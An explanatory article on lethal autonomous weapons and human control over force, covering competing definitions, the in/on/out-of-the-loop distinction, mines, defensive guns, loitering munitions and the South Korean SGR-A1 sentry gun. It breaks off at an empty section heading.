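# Lethal autonomous weapons and human control over the use of force

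## What an autonomous weapon is and where a person can stand in the decision to fire

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons "killer robots". Weapons that already work this way include mines, the rapid-fire guns that protect warships from missiles, the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area until a target appears and then destroys itself in the attack.

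Armed forces have mostly kept tight limits on autonomous weapons other than mines. An operator watches almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, and the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The ICRC sees those limits loosening as militaries bring artificial intelligence into targeting, develop swarms and build autonomous weapons for offensive use. States have debated the matter for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They disagree over how much of the decision to use force a person must keep.

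### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. A machine can take over any of the steps. To find a target, a sensor sweeps an area for heat, movement, sound or a radar signal, or detects weight on a pressure plate. To identify it, the weapon compares the reading with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target, such as the outline of a tank or the pulses of an air-defence radar. Tracking means following the object as it moves. Firing includes the flight to the target, and many munitions steer themselves during the last part of that flight, a process engineers call terminal guidance. Assessing means checking whether the target still moves or transmits.

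The ICRC objects to the loose description of a machine as "deciding" to attack, on the ground that a human always makes the decision to launch. An autonomous weapon changes what that human decides about. An officer who picks out one vehicle through a sight decides whether to attack that vehicle, at a known place and time, whereas an officer who activates an autonomous weapon decides whether to allow attacks on a category of objects, within some area and for some length of time. The second officer does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, because the weapon fires when a sensor reading matches a stored profile.

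Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous so long as an operator selects what it attacks. The weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. Software can therefore do nearly all the work in a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, as an example. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after the data link failed, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

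### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that made an early case for banning these weapons, sorted them by where a person stands in relation to the loop of steps. Its terms are still the usual ones. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can stop it in time.

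Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone to search ten kilometres of road for an enemy air-defence vehicle. The camera picks up a shape beside a barn, and the software classifies it as a match for the stored profile.

If the operator is in the loop, the drone sends her the picture and keeps circling. She sees launch tubes and nobody nearby, she approves, and the drone dives. If she sees a milk tanker instead and withholds approval, or if she isn't looking at the screen, the drone does not attack.

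If she is on the loop, the same drone sends her the same picture with a ten-second countdown, and it dives when the countdown ends unless she presses a button to abort. If she is looking away this time, the drone hits the milk tanker and sets it on fire.

In the out-of-the-loop version, the brigade expects the enemy to jam its radio, so it sends the drone without a link. When the software finds an object that matches its target, the drone dives at it. The operator learns only afterward what the drone hit, if at all.

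The three versions have the same camera, software and warhead. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, and a weapon can change from one to another in mid-flight. If jamming cuts the link during the countdown, and the designers built the drone to carry on regardless, the operator has gone from on the loop to out of it. A countdown too short for her to understand the picture has the same effect, even if the link is working. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human on the loop was effectively out of it.

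Orders can also change a person's role in the decision to fire. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. On this account, a drone that could operate as an autonomous weapon is semi-autonomous in use because its makers and users choose to run it that way. An inspector who took apart a captured Altius might learn its capabilities but would still have to ask its crew which of them they allowed it to use.

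### Three definitions, and a fourth by consensus

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets (apply force to them) without further input from an operator. This includes supervised weapons, because a weapon that needs no input to attack is still autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop.

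The two American definitions overlap, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its users intend. The Altius meets both, if the accounts of it are right. The directive's approval procedure partly resolves this problem by treating a weapon with both modes of operation as autonomous.

The ICRC's definition is close to the American one. It covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, meaning that after a person activates the weapon, sensor information and a generalised target profile trigger the strike. A weapon that is autonomous only in navigating, or in locking on to a target someone has already defined, does not qualify. The plainest difference is that the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones, because a weight or a magnetic field sets them off, while the American directive expressly does not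 apply to them.

China proposed something much narrower in April 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post that quotes a journal article on the subject, gives five essential features, and a weapon has to have all of them:

- it carries a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets;
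- it evolves, in that it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands what it can do.

The American, ICRC and Chinese definitions classify the Harpy differently. This Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition, and it meets the ICRC's because a radar signal triggers the attack. It does not meet the fourth condition of the Chinese definition, because it attacks only emitting radars, and it presumably does not meet the fifth either, because a munition that homes on a signal has no need to learn. Even an anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it and which nobody can call off, meets only the first four of the five Chinese conditions.

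It is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five features, since a commander has little use for one that attacks regardless of target and that nobody can switch off. Lawfare described the Chinese characterisation as very narrow, with many exclusions, and noted that the paper appeared only days before China's delegation called for a ban. A ban based on this characterisation would not cover the Harpy or its successors. China later used much the same list to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The list is better suited to that purpose than to defining autonomy, because it describes what a state might agree to give up.

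On 4 September 2026 the group of government experts that meets under the CCW adopted a characterisation by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, without intervention by the person operating the system, "in a way that results in loss of life". It omits China's extra conditions about termination, indiscriminate killing and learning. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success and examines what it leaves open. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to components with a meaningful link to the weapon. That would have excluded a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating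 together" is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a second confirms it and the nearest launcher fires, the combination that makes up the weapon may differ from one attack to the next. Sari adds that "capable", read literally, could cover any sensor that might feed such an attack, and so create a duty of legal review that the drafters may not have intended. The chair of the talks maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

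Others feared that the definition would be narrowed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. After the definition was adopted without a vote in September, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported a rights group's complaint that it seemed watered down. Both readings have some merit. The looser link between components widens the class, while the words about loss of life may narrow it. By comparison, the Department of Defense applies its own directive to non-lethal force too, and the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from the previous December, had no such phrase outside the name "lethal autonomous weapon system". That draft also clarified that a weapon stays within the characterisation even when a human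 operator sets the parameters of its targets, so telling a drone what kind of thing to attack is different from selecting a target.

### Neither artificial intelligence nor an empty cockpit

Autonomy concerns the selection and engagement of targets, so even a simple weapon can be autonomous. In a pressure-activated mine, for example, the pressure plate is the sensor and the weight threshold is the target profile. The ICRC says the technology may be rudimentary and need not involve artificial intelligence. Machine learning still matters because it can make a weapon's behavior harder to predict and explain, and a weapon raises additional legal problems when its user cannot predict what it will strike.

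Autonomy also doesn't depend on whether anyone is aboard. The US Department of Defense applies its directive to armed platforms with crews as well as to remotely operated ones, and has a special category for supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and other platforms against sudden or massed attack. A drone with nobody on board may not be an autonomous weapon, because a remote pilot may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026.

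### The formation that scatters

The American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", because a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a group and leaves the weapon to engage the targets in it. The Department of Defense describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank.

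Just Security describes a hard case for this definition. Aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. The formation looks like a specific target group, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

There is a fair case that they may, because the operator selected those tanks and they remain the same tanks when they drive behind a barn. If a reconnaissance aircraft kept every one of them in view and passed their positions to the swarm, the drones would attack exactly the vehicles a person chose. The directive does not require certainty either. It classes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on only after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only selected targets are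 in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Without that unbroken tracking, the case fails, because a drone's sensors can register the shape and heat of a tank but not which formation it belonged to twenty minutes ago. In practice the instruction becomes "attack tanks of this model inside this area", and the definition excludes a model of tank. A boundary on the map helps less than one might expect. A tank at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so if the formation dispersed as soon as reconnaissance saw it, its members could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres. That circle may well contain other tanks, including some that their crews have abandoned.

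The directive requires a weapon to break off or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A swarm with a working radio could send back pictures of the dispersed tanks and wait, but a jammed one would have to return or crash. A brigade that expects jamming therefore has a strong incentive to define its intentions broadly at the outset, so that the swarm never reaches those limits.

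Just Security concludes that the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike. It recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly bound a group must be. Whether someone has tracked the group seems to matter more than how tightly bound it is. If someone has watched the group continuously, it remains the group a person selected, however far it spreads. Once everyone loses sight of it, the swarm has only a description to match. The same swarm, with the same software, can therefore be semi-autonomous when it takes off and autonomous when it arrives, which is awkward for a policy that classifies weapons before anyone fields them.

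### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to the swarm however it is labelled. Three of its rules are central to the argument over autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check what the target is, choose means and methods that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive.

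Distinction is the easiest rule to apply to the scattered tanks, because a tank is a military objective by its nature and stays one when it moves. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a military objective only while it carries troops, but its outline is the same on both trips. A tank's outline also stays the same when its crew is trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder to apply. The commander could reasonably expect no civilian deaths when the tanks were on open ground, but one has since parked against a block of flats. The drone's target profile describes only tanks, so it doesn't account for the flats.

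Under the ICRC's reading of the law, people must make these judgments, and for an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. The commander therefore has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Tanks under threat of attack can be expected to scatter and hide near buildings. An operator with a live picture could see the block of flats and abort. If the brigade sends the swarm out of contact, it has to take that precaution before launch, by excluding the town from the search area or setting the drones to end their search after a few minutes.

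## How mines, defensive systems and loitering munitions differ

The size of the search area and the length of the search, which the brigade could limit as precautions, also help to distinguish the autonomous weapons already in service. An antipersonnel mine, a ship's anti-missile gun and a radar-hunting drone can all attack without anyone's approval. Yet most states have renounced the mine, while navies have used the gun in automatic mode for decades with few objections. Six factors help to explain the difference: what sets the weapon off, whether it attacks people or objects, how large an area it covers, how long it stays active, whether its user can recall it, and how much the user knows about the eventual target.

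| | Antipersonnel mine | Defensive system (Phalanx, Iron Dome) | Loitering munition that searches alone (Harpy) | Loitering munition with an operator (Switchblade, Harop in its usual mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | A foot on a plate or a leg against a wire | An object with the speed and path of an incoming threat | A radar signal that matches its target profile | An operator who has seen the target on video |
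| People or objects? | People | Missiles, rockets and shells; some types also engage aircraft | Radars | Whatever the operator picks, including vehicles with people in them |
| How large an area? | A footprint, or the length of a wire | From the space around one vehicle to a whole city | A search area that the user sets before launch | The area the operator can search by camera |
| How long? | Years, unless it has a timer | As long as the crew leaves it on; each engagement takes seconds | Up to nine hours (Harpy NG) | About ten minutes for the Switchblade, longer for larger types |
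| Can the user recall it? | No | Yes, by switching it off | No, in the original version | Yes, until shortly before impact, if the radio link holds |
| What does the user know about the target? | Where the attack will happen, but not whom it will hit or when | That it is heading for whatever the system protects | Its type and rough location, but not which one it is or what stands beside it | Which target it is, and what the camera shows around it |

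Loitering munitions have two columns because some search for targets on their own and others depend on an operator. The answer to the last question depends heavily on the other five. A narrow trigger, a small area and a short active life each reduce the number of things that could set the weapon off. A user who can recall the weapon can also act on new information.

### Antipersonnel mines

An antipersonnel mine is an explosive charge that its victim sets off, usually by stepping on a pressure plate or walking into a tripwire. Neither trigger can distinguish a soldier from a child, because either person can press the plate or catch the wire. Raising the plate's weight threshold would not help much, because a mine that spared small children would still kill adult civilians. It could do so ten years after an armistice, because the mine remains active when the war ends.

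The engineer who lays a mine knows where it will explode more precisely than the user of almost any other weapon in the table, but doesn't know who will be there when it does.

A command-detonated charge can use the same explosive as a mine, but it goes off only when a soldier presses a switch. The soldier waits at the other end of a cable and sees who is coming, so he can detonate the charge against an enemy patrol but not a school class. This keeps a human in the loop. The ICRC counts victim-triggered mines as autonomous weapons, but not command-detonated charges.

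In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, the German security researcher Frank Sauer (2024) argues against treating the simplest mines as autonomous in selecting and engaging targets. A tripwire mine, he says, is either off or on and does not select targets. He does count anti-tank mines whose sensors pick out a target, though he calls their autonomy crude. His example is the PARM, a German mine from the Cold War that stands on a tripod beside a road and fires an armour-piercing charge into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road. A car can drive over the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to change the amount of light that gets through, which triggers the mine.

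Sauer's distinction between the PARM and an antipersonnel mine is hard to maintain, because the PARM's cable and the mine's pressure plate both trigger when pressure passes a threshold. The PARM's threshold roughly separates tanks from cars, which matters in law, while the plate's separates people from small animals. The ICRC's classification therefore seems more consistent, even if "autonomous" is an odd word for such a simple device. Sauer is surely right that a pressure plate selects targets very badly, but a mine can do so and still count as an autonomous weapon.

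The label has some practical importance because the ICRC treats the law on mines as a model for limits on other autonomous weapons. In 1907, states agreed that certain contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them. In 1996, they adopted rules that require some land mines to be fenced and monitored, and that limit how long some can function. These rules address duration and recall, the fourth and fifth questions in the table, but not the trigger. Most states decided soon afterwards that the rules were not enough for antipersonnel mines.

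### Defensive systems

Air-defence systems have been able to fire automatically since the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first, the Mark 56. At least 89 countries had such systems by 2017, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). The operating principle has hardly changed. A radar detects a moving object, a computer works out its speed and path, and a gun or missile engages it if it counts as a threat.

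Phalanx, an American gun with its own radar, is a warship's last protection against missiles that have got past everything else. Its control system applies three tests to an object on the radar:

- whether the object is getting closer;
- whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path;
- whether its speed falls within a set range.

The gun doesn't engage objects that are too fast or too slow, although the crew can adjust the limits by hand. Against missiles, it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file. At that rate, a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds. After firing, the gun automatically assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

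None of the three tests establishes what the object is. Phalanx's target profile consists entirely of behaviour, so a friendly aircraft that flew straight at the ship at a speed the profile covers would fit it. Militaries deal with this problem partly by feeding air-defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and by marking out zones in which it is safe to fire, as they generally do. Larger systems often have a device that sends a radio query to an approaching aircraft and waits for a coded reply, but short-range guns such as Phalanx seldom do. According to SIPRI, these devices can positively identify only friends, so an aircraft that does not answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder.

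Iron Dome, the Israeli system against rockets, covers a much larger space, such as a city or a stretch of border. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land to assess whether it is worth intercepting. A rocket heading for an empty field may not be intercepted, which saves an interceptor for one heading for a street. Patriot, an American missile system that can engage aircraft as well as missiles, detects and tracks targets in a similar way. Classifying them is harder, because an aircraft has people in it and may be on either side, and Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft by mistake.

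All these systems have a manual mode, in which a human approves each launch ("in the loop"), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself within limits the crew has set while a human supervises ("on the loop"). SIPRI assumes that short-range guns normally run on automatic because they are the last line of defence, and says that the choice for Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the kind of threat and how close it is. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders know more about what the modes allow than about how often crews use each one.

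Vehicle protection systems leave people the least time to intervene. They detect an anti-tank missile or rocket by radar, infrared or ultraviolet light, compute its path, and fire small rockets or a shotgun-like blast to break it up or knock it off course. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light. SIPRI found that all 17 models it examined carry out the whole sequence by themselves, too quickly for a human to authorise or supervise the shot.

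The crew can still switch the system off, so they have real control over whether it is active, but not over any one interception. By Human Rights Watch's test, the crew is effectively out of the loop. Many of the least controversial autonomous weapons therefore have no human supervising each shot.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. The usual explanation is speed. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and a crew that had to confer would lose the ship. Speed makes automatic fire useful, but whether it is tolerable depends on the other factors in the table. The target is a munition already on its way to kill someone, and hardly anything else moves at that speed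 on that path. The weapon covers a limited space that its crew knows well, the people it endangers by mistake are often the people it protects, and the attack is over in seconds.

A weapon's surroundings also affect the risk of hitting the wrong target. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, notes that earlier autonomous functions, except those in mines, operated in simpler environments, with fewer fixed objects and vehicles to confuse with the target. The sky above an ocean is among the simplest. The Centurion, the land-based version of the Phalanx, can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship-based version can also fire at surface craft. SIPRI thinks this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong target or bystanders is higher on land.

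Vehicle protection systems, which often operate among people, have been less fully accepted. The United States pioneered the technology but had not formally fielded it by 2017, in part because explosive countermeasures could injure civilians or friendly soldiers near the tank. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties, which is encouraging but covers only one system in one campaign. Trophy also has a feature relevant to recall. Published details suggest that, when fitted to an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails, whereas the brigade's drone carried on when jammed.

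### Loitering munitions

SIPRI places loitering munitions between guided missiles and reusable armed drones. A guided missile usually attacks a target that someone has already chosen, whereas a loitering munition can fly to an area and then find its target there.

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used radar-seeking missiles and decoy drones to suppress air defences. A radar-seeking missile is over the area only briefly, so a radar crew can switch off its transmitter and wait for the danger to pass. Waiting works much less well against a munition that stays overhead, because the radar cannot detect aircraft while it is off and can be attacked as soon as it transmits again.

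The Harpy flies to its search area by satellite coordinates or a route programmed before launch. There it turns on a seeker that picks up radar signals and compares them with a target profile. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at its source without anyone approving the attack. The later Harpy NG can carry several programmed scenarios, with rules about which targets to prefer and which to attack if those do not appear. Most loitering munitions that find no target destroy themselves, though some of the larger ones can return to base.

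The Harop, an upgrade of the Harpy, adds a mode in which an operator uses optical and infrared sensors to look for other targets and examine them. It retains an autonomous mode, apparently only for attacks on air defences. The operator can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact and order the Harop to resume circling or to destroy itself. SIPRI calls the operator-controlled mode human-in-the-loop. That label is right if the Harop needs the operator's approval before it dives, but if she can only call off an attack that would otherwise go ahead, she is on the loop.

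In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with an operator in control. One target was a bus full of volunteers. A radar seeker could not have found the bus, but an operator with a camera could find it and look for signs of who was on board. The operator may still have judged wrongly, and the camera did not make the judgment any easier.

The Switchblade is one of the smaller loitering munitions. A soldier can carry the basic version in a backpack, launch it from a tube and fly it by video. It stays up for about ten minutes, which is long enough to reach and inspect an enemy position that a squad already knows about but leaves little time to search for other targets. On most of the six questions, the Switchblade is closer to a slow guided missile than to the Harpy, though the Harpy is also a loitering munition.

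### What a long search does to the user's knowledge

The ICRC argues that the larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely it is that the user's assessment at launch will no longer hold. Suppose, in a simple model, that a commander has seen one enemy air-defence vehicle and wants to destroy it with a munition that searches an area *A* for a time *t*. Other objects that match the same target profile are spread over the countryside at a density *d* per square kilometre, and new ones arrive at a rate *r* per square kilometre per hour. On average, the munition will come across *A*(*d* + *rt*) of these other objects.

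Suppose there is one such object per hundred square kilometres at first, and one more arrives per hundred square kilometres every hour. If the munition searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will encounter about 0.01 of them on average, so whatever it hits is almost certainly the intended vehicle. If it searches a hundred square kilometres for nine hours, it will encounter ten on average. If it attacks the first match it finds, and each match is equally likely to be found first, the chance that it hits the intended vehicle falls to about one in ten.

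The numbers are invented, and a real seeker would miss some objects while others would drive away. But the effects of area and time would still multiply, so the user of a weapon that can both search widely and wait for hours knows much less about the target than the user of one that can only search widely.

How much it matters that a commander cannot be certain which object a loitering munition will strike depends on what else could trigger an attack. A commander who launches a Harpy against an air-defence network may accept a strike on any radar in it, so the uncertainty matters little. The ICRC contrasts two target profiles. A weapon that responds to the signature of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers carries a high risk of attacking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. That risk grows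 with a longer search, which under the submarine profile would mostly find more enemy submarines.

The longer a weapon searches, the more its target's surroundings can change. A mobile radar that was in a field at launch may be in a hospital car park eight hours later, so the Harpy's narrow trigger only partly offsets the risk of its long search.

Some missiles raise the same difficulty without loitering. The operator of the British Dual-Mode Brimstone can assign it an area to search for armoured vehicles instead of a specific target. It reportedly uses radar images to rule out cars, buses and buildings. Before launch, the operator must assess whether civilians or friendly forces might be in the area. After launch, the missile works by itself unless someone guides it with a laser. The search is brief, so the assessment has little time to go out of date, but the operator is still approving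 a type of target within an area, not a specific target.

Armed forces have also been wary of such weapons. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering munitions that could complete an attack by themselves, but cancelled them. Cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting contributed, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI could identify only four operational types that could find, track and attack targets by themselves. All were Israeli, and their autonomous modes seemed to be reserved for attacking air defences. Later accounts of the Kargu-2 in Libya and the V2U in Ukraine suggest that other armies have not limited autonomous attacks to air defences.

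### A defensive gun turned on people

The three classes differ on several questions at once, so it is hard to tell from the table which differences matter most. Weapons that fall between the classes make this easier to judge.

In 1999 the US Navy began to install a version of the Phalanx gun with a camera and infrared sensor so that it could also engage small fast boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. A US Navy fact sheet archived in 2004 describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft, but as having a "man-in-the-loop" system for these newer threats. The ship, the gun, the defended space and the crew's ability to switch the gun off are unchanged, but the sensor reading is a less reliable sign of an attack. An object that skims the waves towards a warship at the speed of a missile is almost certainly a missile, while a speedboat on the same course may carry a bomb or civilians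 whose steering has jammed. Boats are also slower, which gives a person time to look. The fact sheet does not give the Navy's reasons for keeping a person in the loop against the newer threats, but both differences support doing so.

Sentry guns can target people directly. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. Like the SGR-A1, an older Korean sentry gun, it recognises people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out every step by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. DODAAM kept the option of running the gun without a human in the loop, but told the BBC in 2015 that all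 its customers had chosen to have one.

On most of the six questions, this gun looks like Phalanx. It covers a fixed area, its user can switch it off, and it defends something. It differs on the first two questions, because a person's warmth and movement trigger it and its target is a person. In automatic mode, it would share those two answers with the antipersonnel mine. The gun's buyers evidently did not think that a bounded area and an off switch made up for this. Their preference is fairly strong evidence, because they were not campaigners and could have taken the automatic version.

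American policy makes a similar distinction. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised defensive weapons that engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that intercepts mortar shells by itself over an airbase can be exempt, but one that selects and shoots intruders by itself along the base's fence would need the review, however closely an operator supervised it.

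### A mine with a camera and a classifier

Sauer tests the opposite assumption, that more autonomy is always worse, by imagining a modern PARM with a camera, a heat sensor, a microphone and software trained to recognise the Russian T-72 tank. It fires only if the object on the road weighs as much as a tank and matches the T-72's appearance, sound, heat and exhaust. Soldiers can switch it on and off remotely over an encrypted network.

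The new mine does better than the old one on the first question, because its trigger is narrower, and on the fifth, because its users can deactivate it. Its users also know more about what it will hit. Sauer points out that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble in its tyre might press hard enough on one point of the cable to set off the old PARM, but the new one would not go off, because the truck has no turret. The old mine is already legal, and Sauer concludes that for anti-tank mines, more and smarter autonomy is straightforwardly better than less.

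The argument is strongest if the mine keeps its cable and fires only when both sensors are triggered. The new mine then fires only at things that would also have set off the old one, so adding a camera cannot add victims. A mine that relies on the software alone lacks this guarantee, because small changes in an image can mislead computer vision. An enemy might trick it into firing at a minivan that would not have triggered the cable. Sauer raises this worry himself and suggests the cable as a fallback.

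However, a sensor's veto can also let an enemy tank through. If the enemy hangs branches over the turret or changes the exhaust, one sensor may fail to match and the mine will not fire. An army whose mines keep letting tanks through will want to relax the rule, for instance by accepting three matches out of four. A mine under that rule could fire at something the old PARM would not have fired at. Sauer's conclusion holds for the mine he describes, but it might not hold after a wartime software update that relaxes the rule.

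He also asks what error rate would be acceptable, perhaps one false firing in a million or one in ten million. If the rate applies to each passing civilian vehicle, and a hundred pass each of a thousand active mines every day, one in a million would mean a false firing about every ten days, and one in ten million about every hundred days. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on how many civilians use the road, which is a reason to deploy such mines where there are few civilians and to turn them off when the fighting moves on. If jamming cuts the network, nobody can turn them off, and Sauer leaves open whether they should then disable themselves. A timer would at least limit the damage, as it does in the old PARM.

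None of this applies easily to a mine that attacks people. An antipersonnel mine with a camera and software to recognise rifles and enemy uniforms would spare most children and so improve on the pressure plate. But a T-72 is a military objective whenever a mine detects it, whereas a soldier in enemy uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender. In an example from the ICRC, a sensor could register much the same movements from a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands as from one about to shoulder his weapon and fire. The 1997 ban would cover this mine in any case, because a person's presence would still set it off.

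## The SGR-A1 sentry gun on the Korean border

The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun built for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide that has divided the two Koreas since 1953. Its designers assumed that anyone who entered the strip was an enemy, which meant, roughly, that the gun did not need to tell soldiers from civilians.

Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University, and the South Korean commerce ministry unveiled a prototype on 28 September 2006. The ministry presented it largely as a substitute for conscripts. UPI (2006) quoted an official who hoped it would help the army cope with an expected fall in manpower. Farivar (2006), in *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve*, reported that the government expected to buy 1,000 of the guns at $200,000 each.

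The SGR-A1 is 1.2 metres high and weighs 117 kilograms. It is fixed in place but can turn to follow a target. It has daylight and infrared cameras, software that distinguishes people from animals and objects, and a light machine gun. According to Alexander Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), the gun can engage people up to 800 metres away.

The gun can also challenge an intruder, according to a profile reproduced on DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a page for American veterans of the border. When someone comes within ten metres, voice-recognition software checks for an access code. If the person doesn't give it, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire the machine gun. The machine gun can hit a person 800 metres away, but the profile doesn't specify whether the gun would hold its fire until the person came within ten metres.

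According to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), South Korea ended an early year-long test of the SGR-A1 in autumn 2007 and then halted its plans to replace human guards, because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops crossing the zone. The army tried again in June 2010, installing a unit at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. The unit cost 400 million won (about $330,000), according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). In this trial, heat and motion detectors alerted a command centre, where an operator could order the gun to fire, according to Army Technology.

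### How far it can see

Published detection ranges run from 500 metres to four kilometres, partly because they measure different things. The commerce ministry gave the two best-known figures on the day of the unveiling. UPI reported that the robot could observe from 2.4 miles by day and 1.2 miles at night, or just under four and two kilometres. Redmond Magazine's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006) cited the ministry's news release, which claimed that the robot could distinguish people from moving objects such as vehicles at two kilometres by day and one kilometre at night. These claims are compatible because a camera can show that something is moving at a much greater distance than software can identify it.

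*Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the 500-metre figure as the colour camera's range for detecting movement. This may be what the software could detect by itself rather than what a person could see on a screen, but the article doesn't explain the difference. It also claims that the gun has no speaker, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's account of an alarm and a password.

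Some later reports treated the viewing distance as a shooting distance. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* said the gun could identify and shoot a target more than two miles away, about four times the range Velez-Green gives for its machine gun. None of these ranges comes from an independent test, and the reported failure in 2007 is a reason to treat them all as claims about what the gun can do in good conditions.

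### Whether it can fire by itself

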